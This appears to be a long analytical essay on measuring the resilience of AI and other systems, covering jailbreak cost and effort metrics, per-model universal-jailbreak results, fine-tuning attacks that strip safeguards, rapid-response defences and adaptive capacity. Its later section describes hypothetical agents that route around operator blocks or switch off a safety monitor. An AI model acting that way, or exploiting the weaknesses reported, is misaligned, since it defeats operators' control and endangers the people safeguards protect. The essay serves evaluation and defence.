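Each extra variable makes a weak direction harder to hit by chance. For pushes of size *q*, slightly larger than the worst-case distance σ, Klinshov and colleagues estimate that the share that drive the system out of its stable state grows in proportion to (*q* − σ)^((*N*−1)/2), where *N* is the number of variables. Suppose the threshold is flat and every push is 10 per cent longer than the distance to it. A random push then crosses the threshold about once in 22 tries with three variables and about once in 19,000 with ten, while someone who knows where the threshold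 is can cross it every time.

Basin stability is therefore the better measure for accidents, and worst-case distance is better for attackers, because only attackers choose their targets. Suppose the grid assistant reads 65 meters and fails whenever two particular meters are wrong together. Seven random faults include both of those meters in only 1 per cent of trials, so the assistant would appear to tolerate seven false readings in a test with random faults, but an intruder who knew the weakness could make it fail by falsifying two.

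Even for accidents, high basin stability can be less reassuring than it looks. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) considers repeated pushes that are rare enough for the system to settle between them, so each has the same chance of driving it out of the basin. A system that survives 99 per cent of pushes then has only an even chance of surviving 69 in a row. Another problem, raised by Klinshov and colleagues, is that basin stability depends on which pushes the tester considers possible.

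Both measures are hard to apply to a regime full of holes. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) finds that random sampling reaches its limits for such regimes. If the holes come arbitrarily close to the resting state, the worst-case distance is zero, even if the system survives most disturbances. Klinshov and colleagues' method for finding the shortest distance needs the regime to have a smooth edge. There is little reason to expect a smooth edge among a language model's prompts, because changing one word can change the answer.

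The share also matters for attackers, because they rarely know where the threshold is and have to search for it. If 1 per cent of attempts succeed, an attacker who picks them at random needs 100 on average. Several units that AI testers use measure the effort of this search rather than the distance to the threshold.

### Radius, hours and further training

Image classifiers have a natural distance, because a tester can add up how much each pixel has changed. A *certified radius* is a distance within which provably no change to an image alters the classifier's answer. One method classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that if the noise has standard deviation *s* and the most common answer has probability *p*, no change shorter than *s*Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the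 normal distribution function. With *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 1.16, slightly more than the change from black to white in a single grey-scale pixel.

This formula derives a worst-case guarantee from a share of random pushes. That is consistent with the example of the bowl because the guarantee covers only the majority answer over many noisy copies of an image. A push much smaller than the guaranteed size could still change the classifier's answer to a single clean image.

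For text, testers measure how much effort an attack takes, because there is no comparable measure of distance between texts. Two requests for the same dangerous information can have no words in common, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, uses expert hours to measure the effort needed to break a system's safeguards. The Institute's testers looked for *universal jailbreaks*, which work across a range of malicious requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. They broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took over seven hours and required a new attack. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well.

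Xander Davies of the Institute also reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking a model took five hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. He reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

Expert time is a sensible unit because few people have the skill to attack these systems. But the time needed depends on who attacks and what they try first, so a single figure is only a rough guide. A fortyfold difference is unlikely to be luck alone, especially when only one system was broken through a known weakness.

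For open-weight models, an attacker can also remove a safeguard by training the model further. The size of this disturbance is measured in training examples or steps. A tester chooses a limit, such as refusing fewer than half of a set of dangerous requests, and trains copies of the model on increasing amounts of harmful data until one crosses it. Ji and colleagues varied the amount of data in a similar way. The tester should also vary the data itself and the training settings, because the result that matters is the smallest amount that crosses the limit under any of them. Adding random noise to the weights, which Qwen2.5-7B withstood up to a point, tests for accidental damage rather than attacks, because training moves the weights in a chosen direction.

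Some developers try to make this attack harder by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that such filtering was effective in open-weight models of proteins, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". A safeguard can work well against prompts but fail after a modest amount of training.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

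The nonprofit FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports FAR.AI's July 2026 tests of four leading models. The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. A program chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500.

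To save money, the researchers tried each candidate on 8 requests per domain, then on 24 if it succeeded on at least half of the first 8, and finally on all 72. They counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75 per cent). The average cost is the amount they spent on random candidates divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found.

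| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random candidates | Universal, of 500 expert candidates | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 (estimate) |

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. Their hypothetical attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than 4 succeed, and otherwise continues to 103 requests to confirm that it is reliable. The estimate is

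cost = price per request × requests per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy.

Suppose that a request costs 10 cents, 10 per cent of candidates pass the first screen, and 1 in 50 of all candidates proves universal. The attacker then makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per candidate and spends about $88 on 50 candidates, before multiplying by the redundancy factor. This factor is 1 if the successful candidates are all different and higher if they are near-copies of one another. Applying it to this attacker is hard to justify, because similarity among the successes does not change how soon someone who tries candidates in random order finds the first one.

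By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where no candidate was universal on any of the four models. The amounts also depend heavily on the attacker's procedure. If the attacker skips the first screen, the median cost across domains rises from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini and from $164 to $925 for Grok, but the models stay in the same order.

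The order of the domains by cost is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch statement, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber, the model's weakest domain, at $24. By the second method, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The statement also claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information in every domain. This is too strong, because a jailbreak counted towards that figure if it was universal in a single domain, and none was universal in biology.

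The grader probably made the models look somewhat more resistant to jailbreaks than they were. It used three automated checks, which assessed whether an answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained specific harmful content. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the checks counted 2.3 per cent of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of successful ones. If those rates held throughout, a jailbreak would have to succeed about 98 per cent of the time to score 75 per cent. In biology the checks missed a third of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would have scored only 67 per cent, short of the 75 per cent needed to pass.

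The rates can't hold for every attack, because ten jailbreaks passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The clean result in biology is still weaker evidence than it appears. The zeros for the Claude and GPT models are more convincing, because people checked 100 random attempts on each of two earlier versions, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successes after a second review.

Unlike the Resilience Gap that MLCommons reports, a price lets a developer estimate who could afford to break a system. But FAR.AI's price is closer to basin stability than to worst-case distance, since it depends mainly on the share of random candidates that work. It also excludes the cost of building the toolkit, on the assumption that the attacker already has it. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and usable, but not whether they were correct or would help someone cause harm.

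### Systems that nobody has broken

The $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound, and the actual price is unknown. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 candidates of the same kind would work, so an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues use this reasoning to arrive at $14,200.

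The figure for biology is exactly the same for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it seems to reflect the amount of testing more than the strength of either model. A laboratory that tried ten times as many candidates without success could report a floor ten times as high for the same system. It is more worrying that a developer could describe a system as unbroken after hardly testing it.

A lucky attacker could also spend less than the floor. If exactly 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, an attacker who tried 100 of them would have a 26 per cent chance of success at about 30 per cent of the average cost. So $14,200 is not the least an attacker would have to pay, although Timm and colleagues describe it that way.

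The floor covers only the kinds of attack that were tried, and FAR.AI says that its result "is not a certificate of safety". FAR.AI left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the target's answers, which it describes as powerful but often more complex and expensive. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts were free to develop new attacks, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Those were earlier systems, so the Institute's findings don't contradict FAR.AI's, but they are a good reason not to treat zero successes as proof of safety.

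A lower bound is still useful for comparing systems tested with the same search. The same 1,500 candidates produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two models and none on the other two, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Before comparing lower bounds from different laboratories, a regulator would need to know how many attacks each laboratory tried, what kinds they were, and who designed them.

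### Better attackers

Expertise made a large difference on the models that were jailbroken. Expert candidates produced six times as many universal jailbreaks as random ones on Grok 4.5, and thirteen times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These counts understate the effect, because there were half as many expert candidates. The success rate per candidate rose from 6.3 to 77 per cent for Grok (a factor of 12) and from 1.8 to 46 per cent for Gemini (a factor of 26). An estimate based on random search therefore far overstates the resources a skilled attacker needs.

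Timm and colleagues reply, fairly, that a low-effort random search can still show where a system is weakest. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the average success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, and the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively. But random search had already broken both models, so these results don't show that an expert would fail wherever random search does.

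Any measurement of the time or money an attack takes also goes out of date. The figure falls when attackers learn something new or the model becomes cheaper to run, and it can rise when developers respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, observe that researchers consistently find ways past safeguards and companies can usually fix a weakness once they know about it. The jump from 10 minutes to seven hours shows how much developers can achieve in half a year. A date and a plan for retesting make the figure more useful, but open-weight models are harder to handle because developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

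More recent results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* use a different unit, the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, that chance for chemical weapons was 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries on Neon and 50 on Astra for an even chance of at least one success. Nobody can convert these figures into FAR.AI's prices, because one success is not a universal jailbreak and the attacks were different.

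Whether a price offers enough protection also depends on who the attacker is and how much harm the model could enable. A price of $14,000 might deter a lone teenager, but a state or an organised criminal group could easily afford it. It might be ample for a model that can help only with minor fraud, but far too low for one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Other directions

High tolerance to one kind of disturbance is weak evidence of high tolerance to another. Expert candidates had produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 had none in biology, but in each of the other four domains it had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro's service blocked nearly all plain biological requests before the model answered, but none of the plain cyber requests. A developer who publishes only the biological result could make either model look much safer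 than it is.

More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, and capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

The straightforward remedy is to report each direction separately and set a minimum for each, since an attacker will choose the weakest. The industry also seems to be moving away from single scores. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to use. These ratings describe an attack rather than a system, so they would complement a measure of tolerance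 but not replace it.

Separate minimums don't help with a disturbance that nobody has imagined. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) defines a "minimal critical shock" as the smallest shock from which a system doesn't return, but counts only shocks with a positive probability. If the system returns from all of those, its tolerance is infinite. A tester who overlooked the only attack from which the system doesn't return would assign it a probability of zero and could report infinite tolerance.

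*Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems* (Bennis, 2025) makes a similar distinction for wireless networks. Robust design maintains performance over a limited, known range of stresses, but a network has to recover and adapt when it meets a stress that nobody foresaw. Bennis also points out that engineers can't prepare for every combination of failures as the number of failed parts grows.

Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some kinds of attack secret from developers. The attacks are then new to the safeguards, so the results give some idea of how the system would handle a real surprise. But the tests still include only attacks that the testers thought of.

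Listing the harmful results instead may be more promising, because there are far fewer of them than ways to cause them. A filter that recognises instructions for making a nerve agent can block them however the user obtained them. A grid operator could forbid any switching command that would overload a line, whether the assistant recommended it because of a broken meter, an intruder or something nobody has thought of. Timm and colleagues recommend output filters as one of several layers of defence, but warn that text filters can miss harmful content in an unusual form.

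## Capacity to adapt

Testers can't measure how well a system would tolerate an attack nobody has imagined, but people can learn from such an attack once it happens. If the system then changes so that the next attack does less harm, it has shown adaptive capacity.

Retraining cut the grid assistant's loss from 20 points to 8. Return speed doesn't measure this gain, because an assistant that returns to 95 without changing will lose another 20 points the next time. Tolerance doesn't measure it either, because it describes how much disturbance a system can withstand in its current state. Retraining might raise the assistant's tolerance from seven false readings to nine, and adaptive capacity makes that increase possible.

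If *L*₁ is the loss before the change and *L*₂ the loss after it, the improvement is *L*₁ − *L*₂, or 12 points here. Some of that may come from something other than the retraining, such as less strain on the grid in the second trial. The engineer can check by running the old version again under the new conditions. If it now loses 14 points instead of 20, the retraining accounts for only 6 of the 12. The engineer should also falsify the readings of three other meters, since an assistant that has only learned to ignore the first three is no better prepared for a new fault.

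*Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues, 2023) treats adaptation as the last of four stages, after preparing for a disturbance, absorbing it and recovering from it. The paper finds that researchers very rarely measure more than one resilience property of an AI system at a time. In one case it cites, researchers wanted to know which learning algorithm adapts best when the data change, but they compared only how quickly each algorithm's performance recovered.

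### Woods's four concepts

*Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts the technical uses of "resilience" into rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and the sustained ability to adapt. Rebound is a return to equilibrium, and robustness roughly covers resistance and tolerance. The last two concern adaptation.

*Graceful extensibility* is a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it to the limit of what it can normally handle. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) gives the example of a hospital emergency room after a mass-casualty event. A brittle department might follow its normal procedures until it collapsed, while one that can stretch might borrow staff from other wards, change the order in which it treats people and keep treating the worst injured. In the cup picture, the staff raise the rim while the ball is already rolling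 towards it.

Woods suggests measuring the risk of *saturation* by comparing the room for manoeuvre that a system has left with what it will need. Suppose that dispatchers can check 12 of the grid assistant's recommendations an hour by hand. On a normal day they need to check 3. On a day when many meters fail they check 11, and they catch every error. The grid runs equally well on both days, but on the second the dispatchers have used 92 per cent of their capacity, and two more checks an hour would be too many. A test that scored only the state of the grid would miss this difference. The measure works less well for real surprises, because the tester has to guess how much capacity the next one will require. Room for manoeuvre also has no obvious unit outside simple cases like this one.

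*Sustained adaptability* is the ability to keep adapting as conditions change over the years. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) uses companies that run large websites as an example. Their services keep growing, and even the best of them have frequent outages. Some companies accept small failures at busy times because they learn from them. They review each failure without blaming anyone, then change how they run their equipment. They expect the next fault to be different from the last. A company could get through one bad outage by keeping its engineers at work for three days, which would be graceful extensibility. If half the engineers then resigned, the company would have used up some of its sustained adaptability.

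Woods defines adaptive capacity as a potential that exists before the system needs it, which is broader than Gunderson's idea of staying within a changing regime. A control room with records of faults and staff trained to use them has this capacity even in a year when nothing goes wrong. But a tester can observe the capacity only by making the system adapt, so the 12-point improvement is evidence of it but not a full measure of it.

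The evidence for Woods's account comes mainly from case studies of organisations that coped with surprises or collapsed. Such studies can help explain how adaptation works but can't establish how often it succeeds. Woods argues that pressure to follow the plan, especially the threat of punishment for improvising badly, takes away the initiative people need when the plan no longer fits. A standard that prescribed every step of a dispatcher's response could therefore leave the control room less able to handle a new kind of fault.

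### Who adapts

Woods considers this kind of adaptation a fundamentally human ability, however much technology helps. With an AI system, the model, the developer's safeguards, and the habits of the surrounding society can also change, and each needs a different measurement.

| Who adapts | What changes | What researchers measure or propose to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its answers within a task, its stored notes or its weights | Gain from examples, success as tools change, trend across repeated shocks |
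| Its operators | Procedures, staffing, division of work | How much room for manoeuvre they have left |
| The developer | Filters and new versions of the model | Success of attacks after the developer has seen a few |
| Society | Shared knowledge of threats, rules, habits | How far current practice falls short of the best possible, over time |

An evaluator can easily credit the assistant with an adaptation the dispatchers made. If the dispatchers learn to distrust the assistant whenever a meter shows zero, false readings will do less harm the next month even though the assistant hasn't changed. Moving the assistant to another control room would lose the improvement.

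### Measuring adaptation by the model

The simplest measure is the *adaptability delta* that AlShikh and colleagues proposed for agents. The tester measures an agent's success rate in an unfamiliar field, first without examples ("zero-shot") and then with three to five ("few-shot"), and subtracts the first rate from the second. Lassiter and Bent include it in their 2026 survey as a measure of resilience and adaptation.

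The score penalises an agent that already performs well without examples. In the simulated healthcare figures of AlShikh and colleagues, one agent improves from 62 to 84 per cent with examples and another from 67 to 84 per cent. The first gets a delta of 22 points and the second 17, although the second did better without examples and equally well with them. An agent that completed every task without examples would score zero.

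A high starting success rate also limits how much an agent can gain. The best of the simulated agents gains 27 points in healthcare, finance and law, but only 21 in marketing, where it starts at 79 per cent and can't go above 100. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement would correct for this, since the agent would then score 100 per cent in marketing. But it wouldn't fix the comparison in healthcare, where the agent with the worse start would still score higher, by 58 per cent to 52. The simplest solution is to publish both success rates and rank agents by the second.

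Even a perfect version of this score would measure something rather narrow. A few worked examples help the agent rather than disturb it, and unless someone stores them, the agent loses what it learned when the conversation ends. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) separates two abilities that a success rate can hide: carrying an idea from one problem to a new one, and revising a conclusion when new evidence arrives partway through. An agent can also score well by searching through more possible answers. Kim and Kim propose changing the task or the evidence under controlled conditions and reporting how much computation the agent used. For the grid assistant, a tester could reveal halfway through a trial that a meter is broken and check whether the assistant withdraws the advice it had based on that meter.

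*Δτ-Bench* (2026) changes the tools instead. It records an agent's success rate on successive versions of the software around it, which is closer to what happens to a deployed agent. A task counts as a success if the agent makes all the required changes to a database. As written, this rule doesn't penalize additional changes, so an agent that cancelled the right order and three others would pass. A safety tester would need to count unwanted changes as well.

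*RESMETRIC* (2025), a tool built by Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, looks for improvement across repeated shocks. It finds each dip in a record of performance over time and calculates how low performance fell, how fast it recovered and what level it reached afterwards. It then scores how each of these figures changes from one dip to the next. The score is 0 if the figure gets worse every time, between 0 and 1 if it sometimes improves and sometimes gets worse, and 1 plus the average rate of improvement if it improves every time.

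The improvement score was tested on four classifiers that identify gases in a pipe from sensors that degrade with age. Three classifiers kept learning from new data, and their accuracy stayed above 80 per cent until near the end of the test. The fourth did not learn after its initial training. Its accuracy was always below 80 per cent and got worse over time, yet it received the highest improvement score.

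This is because the score depends on the trend in accuracy across dips, not on its level. A classifier whose accuracy fell to 40 per cent in the first dip, 45 in the second and 50 in the third would score above 1, while one that fell to 95, 94 and 93 would score 0. The result also depended on how the software defined a dip. With one method, a classifier built for lifelong learning had the lowest score of the four. With another, it had only one dip, so there was no trend to calculate, and the score of the classifier that never learned almost doubled. Koenig and colleagues conclude that a naive measure of this kind may not be enough, and their example is good evidence for that.

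A rising score can also hide how the system improved. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of the field, criticizes most evaluations for reporting only the final result. Two methods can reach the same success rate even if one exploited errors in its reward for a time. A tester who wants to know whether adaptation was safe needs records from the whole process.

### Measuring adaptation by the developer

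In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a developer can block new jailbreaks after seeing only a few. They noted that no defence had stopped every attack and that attackers had publicly broken some of the best within hours of release. Their benchmark covers six kinds of jailbreak. They gave each defence one or more successful examples of each kind, then tested it on new attacks of the same kind and then on unseen variants. They also recorded how often the updated system refused harmless requests.

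The defences protected three language models, each behind a filter that checks the user's input. Each defence used another model to write extra training material, up to 1,000 imitations of each kind of jailbreak. The best defence retrained the filter on these imitations. Given one example of each kind, it cut the success rate by 99.6 per cent for further attacks of the same kind and by 93.6 per cent for the unseen variants, while refusing only slightly more harmless requests than before. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Attacks of both sorts succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average without them and 1.3 per cent with the full set.

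This is a much better test than the adaptability delta because it reports how many attacks still succeed and checks for side effects. It also helps that the test gives a separate figure for variants. A defence that searched for telltale text patterns did nearly as well as the retrained filter on familiar attacks but noticeably worse on variants, so a tester who used only familiar attacks would have overrated that defence.

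However, the variants were related to jailbreaks that the defence had seen, so the results don't show how well it would block a seventh kind. The test attacks also seem to have come from fixed sets, whereas a real attacker could study the updated filter and look for its weaknesses. Peng and colleagues raise this possibility and call for more research on it.

The benchmark counts examples rather than time, which may matter more. Suppose a new jailbreak produces 100 dangerous answers a day and the developer takes three days to notice it and update the filter. If the updated filter matched the best result in the benchmark, it would let through one dangerous answer every two and a half days, and these would take another two years to equal the 300 from the first three days. Noticing the attack a day earlier would prevent 100 dangerous answers, while improving the filter further would achieve very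 little.

Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may be inadequate on its own where a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. This is a serious limit for safeguards against biological weapons, where the first successful attempt may be enough to cause the harm. Rapid response suits misuse that requires many exchanges, such as running a fraud, because the developer has a chance to step in before most of the harm is done.

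### The argument for putting adaptation first

*Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (Jin and Lee, 2025) argues that safety researchers should aim for systems that get better under stress. "Antifragile" is Nassim Taleb's word for things that gain from shocks; he uses "resilient" for things that resist shocks and stay the same. Jin and Lee argue that because threats keep changing and fixed tests go out of date, only a system that improves over time will stay safe.

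Jin and Lee define the idea mathematically. Let *V*(π) be how well a policy π works in the real world, π* the best policy there is, and π_*t* the policy that looks best according to what people believe at time *t*. The shortfall is

Δ(*t*) = *V*(π*) − *V*(π_*t*).

In simplified form, their measure is the average shortfall up to time *T*:

*R*(*T*) = (1/*T*) Σ Δ(*t*), summed from *t* = 1 to *T*.

A system is antifragile if *R* falls as *T* increases, and fragile if *R* rises. The beliefs belong to a research group, a company or the whole AI community, so it is largely people who adapt. The definition could therefore be used to measure how well society adapts.

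An average over the whole past changes slowly when performance worsens. If the shortfall is 20 points in the first year and 5, 10 and 11 in the next three, *R* goes from 20 to 12.5, 11.7 and 11.5. Because *R* falls every year, the system counts as antifragile, even though the shortfall has more than doubled since the second year. A system that was only 1 point short every year would not count as antifragile, for the same reason that a good agent gets a low adaptability delta. Because nobody knows the best policy in the real world, Jin and Lee allow a comparison with the best model that people can feasibly build, and suggest estimating the gap with simulations and stress tests.

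A cruder measure of society's adaptation might be easier to collect. Jin and Lee suggest a public register of AI weaknesses, like the one for ordinary software. A regulator could use it to count how often a weakness reported at one company still works at another a year later. They also warn that publishing a weakness too early could help attackers.

The premise that threats change is well supported where there are attackers. Jin and Lee point out that new jailbreaks often appear within days of an update to a model's safeguards, and that researchers repeatedly dismissed new kinds of attack on AI as impractical until someone demonstrated them. The premise is weaker for ordinary faults, since meters have presumably failed in much the same ways for decades. Jin and Lee accept that traditional robustness may be enough in a stable, predictable environment.

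They go further and call catastrophic surprises inevitable. This rests partly on a theorem that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, it is possible to construct mistaken beliefs under which the policy that looks best is disastrous. The theorem shows that such mistakes can exist, not that any particular developer has made one. They also derive a minimum size for the shortfall by assuming that people misjudge the chosen policy far more than the best one, but anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt that assumption. The history of surprise attacks is better evidence for their claim than either result.

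Fixed tests go out of date, but new tests can replace them. LAION-C, for example, found that older image corruptions had turned up in training data. A laboratory could attack an unchanging system with new jailbreaks every year and report its resistance each time without measuring adaptation. If the system failed, somebody would have to change it, so adaptation still matters as a response to the result.

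Jin and Lee add that systems decay when nothing challenges them. This is plausible for dispatchers who no longer practise working by hand, and for models whose developers keep training them on a narrow task. It is wrong for a model with fixed weights, which will respond to the same input next year just as it does today. The gas classifier that never learned became less accurate only because its sensors had aged, so replacing them would have worked as well as retraining.

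The conclusion that only improvement protects is too strong, and Jin and Lee don't quite hold it. They want to keep robust safeguards as a safety net, and they concede that complete antifragility is unattainable when the world changes unpredictably. Whether improvement should come first depends on the period considered and the harm done during it. For example, suppose attacks on system A succeed 10 per cent of the time in the first year, and this rate rises by 5 percentage points a year, while the rate for system B starts at 30 per cent and falls by 5 points a year. B is safer from the fourth year on, but if both face the same number of attacks each year, B has the higher total of successful attacks until the end of the fifth year, when the totals are equal. If a single successful attack could be catastrophic, few people would accept B's higher initial risk in return for its later improvement.

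Learning from failure also requires failures that people can survive. Jin and Lee sensibly recommend provoking them in simulations or small trials, though a simulation contains only the surprises its designers allowed for.

### When the disturbance is a safety rule

Suppose the grid's operator blocks every switching command that would overload a line. The assistant's score drops because some of its usual advice no longer works. The assistant then finds a way the block doesn't cover to get the same result, and its score recovers. The next time the operator adds such a block, the score hardly moves. The assistant has adapted very well by the definition of adaptive capacity, but it has also made the grid less safe.

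The same problem affects the scale of agent abilities that Lassiter and Bent reproduce from another group, which defines adaptability as noticing that an approach has failed and changing strategy in response. The definition doesn't distinguish between cases where an agent should do this, such as when a web page fails to load, and cases where it shouldn't, such as when it is denied permission. An agent told to speed up a job might switch off a safety monitor that was slowing the job down, and it would count as adaptable under this definition.

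Woods describes groups that pursue their own goals at the expense of the whole organisation as "locally adaptive, but globally maladaptive". The description fits the assistant, but it is in tension with the rest of Woods's work, which values people who depart from the plan to keep a system running. A nurse who bends a rule in an emergency usually understands the rule's purpose and can answer for the decision afterwards. Nobody should assume without evidence that either is true of an AI agent. Woods also warns that initiative without direction leads people to work against one another.

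A tester can deal with this by dividing obstacles into faults and restrictions before the trial. The agent should find a way around a fault, but it should stop or ask at a restriction. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks that run into a restriction. One completes 90 but breaks the restriction in 30 of them, while the other completes 65 and never breaks it. A measure of adaptability alone would favour the first. Lassiter and Bent list a measure of *compliance*, the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, whether or not any harm follows. The first agent scores 70 per cent on that measure and the second scores 100. The adaptability and compliance scores should stay separate, since a combined score would let an agent make up for broken rules by finishing more tasks.

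Jin and Lee acknowledge the danger in general terms, listing among their approach's risks uncertainty about how a highly adaptive AI might develop if its values don't fully match human ones. The risk is smaller when people do the adapting. In that arrangement, the assistant runs with fixed weights while the operator records its failures. The developer retrains a copy, tests it on old and new faults and on the restrictions, and releases it only if it passes. The test results then apply to the version in use, and the developer can go back to the old version if something goes wrong. If an assistant rewrites itself every night, last month's results are for a version no longer in use. Regulators limit changes after approval for the same reason.

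Another advantage of Peng and colleagues' best defence is that it changes only the filter, not the model behind it, so the developer can concentrate the new tests on what the filter blocks and what it lets through. The change can still cause problems, for example if the filter starts refusing doctors' ordinary questions about drugs. Peng and colleagues therefore include harmless requests in their benchmark.

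Retesting causes delay, and in the earlier example each extra day would let through another 100 dangerous answers. The operator can prevent most of these by switching off the affected function while the developer works. Moskalenko and colleagues list a similar principle for designing resilient systems, which is to move to a neutral state until someone has diagnosed the problem. For the grid assistant, dispatchers would have to run the network by hand for a few days, so they would need to have kept up that skill.

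## Whether the measures agree

The measures do not always rank systems in the same order, so a standard cannot just use the one that is easiest to test. Return speed, for example, is easy to test, and a regulator would like to use it in place of tolerance and adaptive capacity. This sometimes works, but a simple equation shows that it can also favour the wrong system.

### Three systems

Let *x* be a system's deviation from nominal behaviour, and suppose that

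d*x*/d*t* = −*rx*(1 − *x*/*a*).

Here *r* is the return rate after a small push and *a* is the threshold. A deviation smaller than *a* shrinks towards zero, while a larger one keeps growing. The time a deviation takes to shrink from *x*₀ to *x*₁ is

*T* = (1/*r*) ln[*x*₀(*a* − *x*₁)/(*x*₁(*a* − *x*₀))].

System A has a return rate of 2 per hour and a threshold of 1, while System B has a return rate of 0.5 per hour and a threshold of 4. After a push of 0.5, A takes about 1.5 hours to return to 0.05 and B takes about 4.8, so an engineer who tried only small pushes would choose A. After a push of 2, B takes about 8.7 hours to return to 0.05, but A never returns because the push exceeds its threshold.

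System C starts with B's slow return and A's low threshold, but its threshold grows by half each time it survives a disturbance, perhaps because its operators learn from the experience. The threshold rises from 1 to 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and then 5.1, so it exceeds B's after four disturbances, but C survives that long only if the early ones are mild. C would not survive a disturbance of size 2 at the start, but it would after surviving two smaller ones.

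| | A | B | C at first | C after four disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5.1 |
| Return after a push of 0.5 (hours) | 1.5 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Return after a push of 2 (hours) | Never | 8.7 | Never | 8.4 |
| Shift under a lasting push of 0.1 per hour | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Largest lasting push it can withstand (per hour) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The last two rows concern a lasting push. If it adds a constant *F* to d*x*/d*t*, the system settles where *rx*(1 − *x*/*a*) equals *F*, and no such point exists once *F* exceeds *ra*/4. A is more resistant than B because the same lasting push moves it only a quarter as far. B tolerates a much larger sudden push, but the largest lasting push each can withstand is the same. For the grid assistant, a short burst of false readings and a meter that stays broken could therefore produce different rankings, even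 if the tester looked for the breaking point in both cases.

A test on the day of delivery would put C last or joint last on every row.

### When slowing recovery warns of a threshold

The measures can disagree in this example because *r* and *a* are separate numbers. In some systems a single number controls both. Take

d*x*/d*t* = *m* − *x*².

The system settles at √*m*, and its threshold is at −√*m*, so the distance between them is 2√*m*. The slope at the resting point is −2√*m*, so the return rate is also 2√*m*. If conditions worsen and *m* falls from 1 to 0.01, both fall from 2 to 0.2, and the characteristic time, measured in hours, rises from 0.5 to 5. When *m* reaches zero, the resting point and the threshold meet and vanish, and the system collapses.

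Physicists and ecologists call this lengthening of the return time *critical slowing down*. A tester could use it to detect that a threshold was getting closer by giving the system small, harmless pushes, without crossing the threshold. The example in *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) fits the formula well, because the recovery time of a system's warm state roughly doubles while its distance from the edge of the regime halves. The paper nevertheless treats speed of recovery and ease of escape as separate questions, and warns against merging them into one idea of closeness to a tipping point.

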